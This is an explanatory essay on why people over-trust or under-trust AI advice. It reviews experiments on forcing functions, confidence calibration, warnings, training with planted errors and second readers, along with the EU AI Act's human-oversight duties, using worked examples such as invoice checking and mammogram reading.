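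Showing users a model's own confidence could reduce over-trust if that confidence was accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They judged better when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. But Sonnet's stated confidence was only a rough guide to its mistakes.

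Warnings about possible errors become harder to use as errors get rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose a model flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 answers produce 150 flags, and 60 of them, or 40%, mark real errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 answers produce 110 flags, and only 12 of them, or 11%, mark real errors. A user who checks the flagged answers then finds nothing wrong about nine times out of ten and may start to ignore the flags.

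### Measuring undetected errors in real use

Success rates don't show which failures people caught, so they can't settle whether more capable systems make over-trust less dangerous. To find out, a company would have to take a random sample of the answers its staff had accepted, have independent experts identify the wrong ones, and estimate the harm each error caused. It would then repeat this on the same kind of work after a new release. If the total harm per 1,000 answers fell even though people checked less, those who think over-trust becomes less dangerous would be right about that work. If the harm stayed the same or rose while the model's error rate fell, their opponents would be right.

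Experts conducting such an audit would have to examine about 5,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of telling 40 undetected errors per 1,000 answers from 30. Rare but serious errors are even harder to detect. If one answer in 1,000 contains a disastrous mistake, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the company could conclude that its new system was safe.

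## What reduces over-trust, and at what cost

A company whose audit finds too many undetected errors can change how staff receive the system's advice, how the system indicates uncertainty, how people train for the work and how managers organise it. European law will also require human oversight for some uses. All of these measures have drawbacks. They usually take extra time, and several lead people to reject good advice along with bad.

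People already reject a lot of good advice from AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They accepted 67.8% of right answers and 56.2% of wrong ones with one version of the interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. The share of wrong answers accepted plus the share of right answers rejected comes to 88% for the first version and 87% for the second, where 100% would mean that people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Changing the interface made people more trusting but hardly any better at judging the advice. A measure against over-trust can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgement.

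*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that seeing AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. Radiologists tend to give AI too little weight, so a general warning about AI errors might make their diagnoses worse.

### At the moment of decision

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. Online workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The three forcing functions were:

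- Answer first: people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- Wait: people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- On request: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

On the questions that the AI got wrong, people identified the ingredient as follows:

| | Followed the AI's mistake | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
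| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing functions | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing functions clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people without AI. Across all questions, they did no better than people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately (57% against 56%). Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, this implies that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. They also made the system seem more complex. A 30-second wait per invoice would add 100 minutes a day for a clerk who handles 200 invoices.

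The experiment found no significant differences between the three methods, but having people answer before they see the AI's assessment has the clearest rationale. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* explains that a person who has already judged a case should be less likely to anchor on the AI's assessment, that is, to start from it and adjust too little.

Later experiments suggest that people often over-trust AI advice even when they answer first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw the ordinary advice followed it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and differed from their own answer.

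*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment with 48 physicians. Half saw the AI's recommendation immediately, and half made their own diagnosis first. The AI became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Only three physicians in each group mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes, ten of the 24 who saw the AI's recommendation first said they had noticed the decline, as did eight of the 24 who made their own diagnosis first. There was no sign that diagnosing first helped, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The physicians who diagnosed first also became less confident in their own diagnoses, although their accuracy had not fallen.

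Forcing functions may also help least where people most need them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing functions can increase automation bias, and that physicians who see too many alerts stop responding to them.

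Over-reliance also depends on what the system asks people to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining the two did not help further and may have done harm.

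However, users thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two kinds of question by asking its users would pick the less effective one. The finding also offers a partial answer to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, since one well-chosen question may be more effective than several.

A system can also withhold the answer. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, an answer, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola explains that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors.

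Because this effect is delayed, a company can't judge an assistant only by how much time it saves in the first weeks. But following instructions takes longer than copying an answer, and the extra effort may not be worthwhile for a routine invoice.

### In the system's output

Developers often check whether a system's stated confidence is accurate with a measure called expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

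ECE = Σ_g (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose an accountant's assistant books 100 invoices and states one of two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Booked correctly | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 points | 8 points |

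The expected calibration error is 3 + 8 = 11 percentage points. The developer could remove it, at least for these invoices, by making the assistant state 90% instead of 95% and 50% instead of 70%. The accountant would then know that half the invoices in the less confident group need correcting.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. If the assistant stated 74% confidence for every invoice, its calibration error would be zero, because the assistant is right about 74 of the 100. But the accountant couldn't use the scores to decide which invoices to check.

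An assistant can also be well calibrated on average and still fail often in unusual cases, as with the forecaster's rare storms. Suppose it states 95% confidence on each of 1,000 invoices and gets 940 of the 980 routine ones right, but only 10 of the 20 unusual ones. It is right on 95% overall, so its calibration error is zero, even though it gets half the unusual invoices wrong.

High confidence scores can also lead people to make less effort, as *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment. This saves time if the confidence is justified, but it makes people less likely to catch a brittle system's worst mistakes, which the system makes with high confidence.

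*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answers when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, for example with "I'm not sure, but". This helps only if the answers they stop relying on are mostly wrong.

Bo and colleagues measured both sides of this. Besides the ordinary advice, they tested a standing reminder to verify the information, highlighting of words the model had been unsure about, and advice that argued for an answer without naming it. These are the results for the law test, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

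| Kind of advice | Followed good advice | Followed wrong advice | Over-reliance plus under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 90% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 73% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 86% |
| Without naming the answer | 58% | 37% | 79% |

The reminder had the most promising result. With it, people followed more good advice and less wrong advice in one of the two tasks, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of how appropriately people relied on advice across the two tasks. Only this one was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily happen by chance. None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy, and advice that didn't name the answer took people significantly longer to use.

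Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a reminder may also lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial in medical education in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

More specific warnings may work better. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting. In the second, 93% of people who had been told about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. However, the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24.4% and 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance). It is also much harder to tell which answers are wrong than to know that a system makes mistakes.

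Highlighting worked better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), where colour-coding helped people who searched with a language model notice errors. The kind of uncertainty being highlighted may explain the difference. Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. An improbable number in a search result may well be wrong, but an improbable word in a logical argument may just be unusual phrasing.

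### In training

Many people first see a new system work on examples it handles well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that imitated this. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

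Expertise therefore gave some protection, but far too little. The experiment had no group that saw mistakes among the first ten cases, so it doesn't show how much the perfect start contributed. It does suggest that training should include cases the system gets wrong, along with the correct answers.

Training people to anticipate a system's errors requires a list of its typical failures, which may go out of date with the next release. Stringham and colleagues found that people who learn to anticipate a model's errors may not make better decisions.

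A company can continue this training during ordinary work by inserting some wrong answers, checking whether staff catch them, and telling staff which ones they missed. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and the firm adds 30 invoices with planted errors. Now 4.9% of the invoices the accountant checks contain errors, instead of 2%, so checking seems less pointless. If she catches 18 of the 30 planted errors, the firm can estimate that she catches about 60% of the real ones, though with so few cases the true share could be from 42% to 75%. The estimate assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, both she and the firm will overestimate how many real errors she catches.

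Checking all 1,030 invoices at a minute each takes 1,030 minutes. If the reviewer catches 90% of the 20 real errors, she prevents 18. Checking saves time overall only if each undetected error would take up more than about 57 minutes. Planted errors make more sense for medical scans than for most invoices, but a planted error that someone forgets to remove from a scan could harm a patient.

Direct evidence on planted errors in AI-assisted work is scarce. A trial would have to measure how many real errors staff catch, because staff may learn to recognise only the planted ones.

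### In the organisation

People can't check carefully if they have no time. A clerk who processes 200 invoices a day would need 3 hours 20 minutes to check each one for a minute. If her manager tells her to check everything but keeps the same target, she will probably skim. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and managers' approval of an AI system can make relying on it socially and mentally rational. He recommends making sure that staff can use their right to override the system in practice.

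Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that motivating people to look for errors costs more as AI systems improve and errors get rarer. If an accountant takes one minute per check and catches 90% of errors, she finds one error about every 11 minutes when an AI assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and one about every 111 minutes when it is wrong 1% of the time. The reward for each error found would have to rise tenfold to pay her equally well for her time.

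Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at all of them. The accountant could then concentrate on the few kinds of invoice the AI handles badly. This advice is a poor fit for brittle systems, because people can't easily predict where they will fail.

A second reader can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose the assistant makes 100 mistakes and the accountant catches 60. A colleague who also catches 60%, independently of her, finds 24 of the other 40, which leaves 16. But if both see the same convincing explanation, the colleague may catch only 20% of the mistakes that the accountant missed, which leaves 32. If they work independently but each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 40%, then 36 remain. The firm would be paying for two readers to catch four more mistakes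 than one careful reader. Second readers are probably most useful if they judge the case before they see the assistant's answer or their colleague's verdict.

Scheduled work without AI is meant to preserve the skill people need to notice mistakes, but it can cause more mistakes than it prevents. In the polyp example, the doctor at full skill misses 250 of 1,000 polyps alone and about 17 with the program. Once she has lost some skill, she misses about 27 with the program. If switching off the program one day in ten fully preserved her skill, she would miss about 40, most of them on the days without the program. That is 13 more than if the hospital left the program on and let her lose some skill.

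She could instead practise on recorded examinations, which puts no patient at risk. She could also search each section of the bowel by herself before the program shows its boxes, though this would make the examination longer. Working without AI may not protect her habits, since the Polish endoscopists did plenty of it and their detection rate still fell.

### In law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Article 26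 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were originally due to apply to many uses from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and grading students, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

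Spatola warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". The Act and similar rules assume that adding a person will reduce errors, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, which covers research by Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos. In the two researchers' experiments, people made better decisions when a system learned which kind of help to give than when it always gave the answer with an explanation.

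An experiment on grading supports the critics. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list next to the exercise stated which of its five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. Some saw an exercise that deserved 8 and others one that deserved 2. The researchers randomly told them that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark, and its average distance from the fair one was:

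| Suggested mark of 5 | "Colleague" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that these corrections were 0.3 points, or 22%, smaller. Teachers corrected lenient marks slightly more when they thought an AI had given them, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment can't show whether teachers reject good advice from an AI, because the suggested mark was always wrong.

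Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks because they saw the AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both situations. The effect of the label was small compared with the errors that remained under either label. The suggested mark was three points from the fair mark, and teachers' final marks were still about 1.5 points or more away on average.

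No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. But the graders were trained experts who were allowed to override the mark and had a list that gave them the answer. A school could meet most of Article 14's requirements and still have oversight this weak. To check, it would have to measure how many wrong marks its teachers correct, as well as record that a teacher reviewed each mark.

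### Which measures teach people where a system fails

To learn where a system fails, people have to find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

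When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the previously accurate model 67% of the time and the previously inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive. Everyone had answered the questions before talking to the model, so committing to an answer first did not by itself teach people whether to trust the model.

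By this standard, delays and advice on request only slow people down, because they give no information about the system's mistakes. People who answer first learn where they disagree with the system but not who is right. Ghosh and colleagues' questions about assumptions may help someone find a fault in one plan, but they don't show how often the system makes that mistake. General warnings and reminders give even less detail. People can learn from confidence scores which kinds of case the system is more likely to get wrong, if the scores are accurate for those cases.

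Practice on known failures most closely resembles the feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiment, as do planted errors that the company reveals afterwards. A second reader can also teach the first if they discuss their disagreements and later learn the right answer. People who work without AI learn about their own skill, but they learn about the system only if they can compare their answers with its answers and the correct ones.

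Jones and colleagues tested an easier kind of learning than most users need to do. People had to learn whether to trust a model in general, after only a few conversations, while a radiologist has to learn which scans her AI program misreads. Because feedback on real scans is often slow, a hospital could have her practice on stored scans with known diagnoses. She would commit to her own answer, look at the program's, and then see the correct diagnosis.

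If an AI program is wrong on 2% of scans, a radiologist would need to review about 500 ordinary scans to see ten failures, but only 20 from a practice set in which half are failures. But the practice set could make her think the program is wrong half the time. The hospital would have to tell her the program's real error rate and mix in enough ordinary scans for her to learn when to accept its answer.
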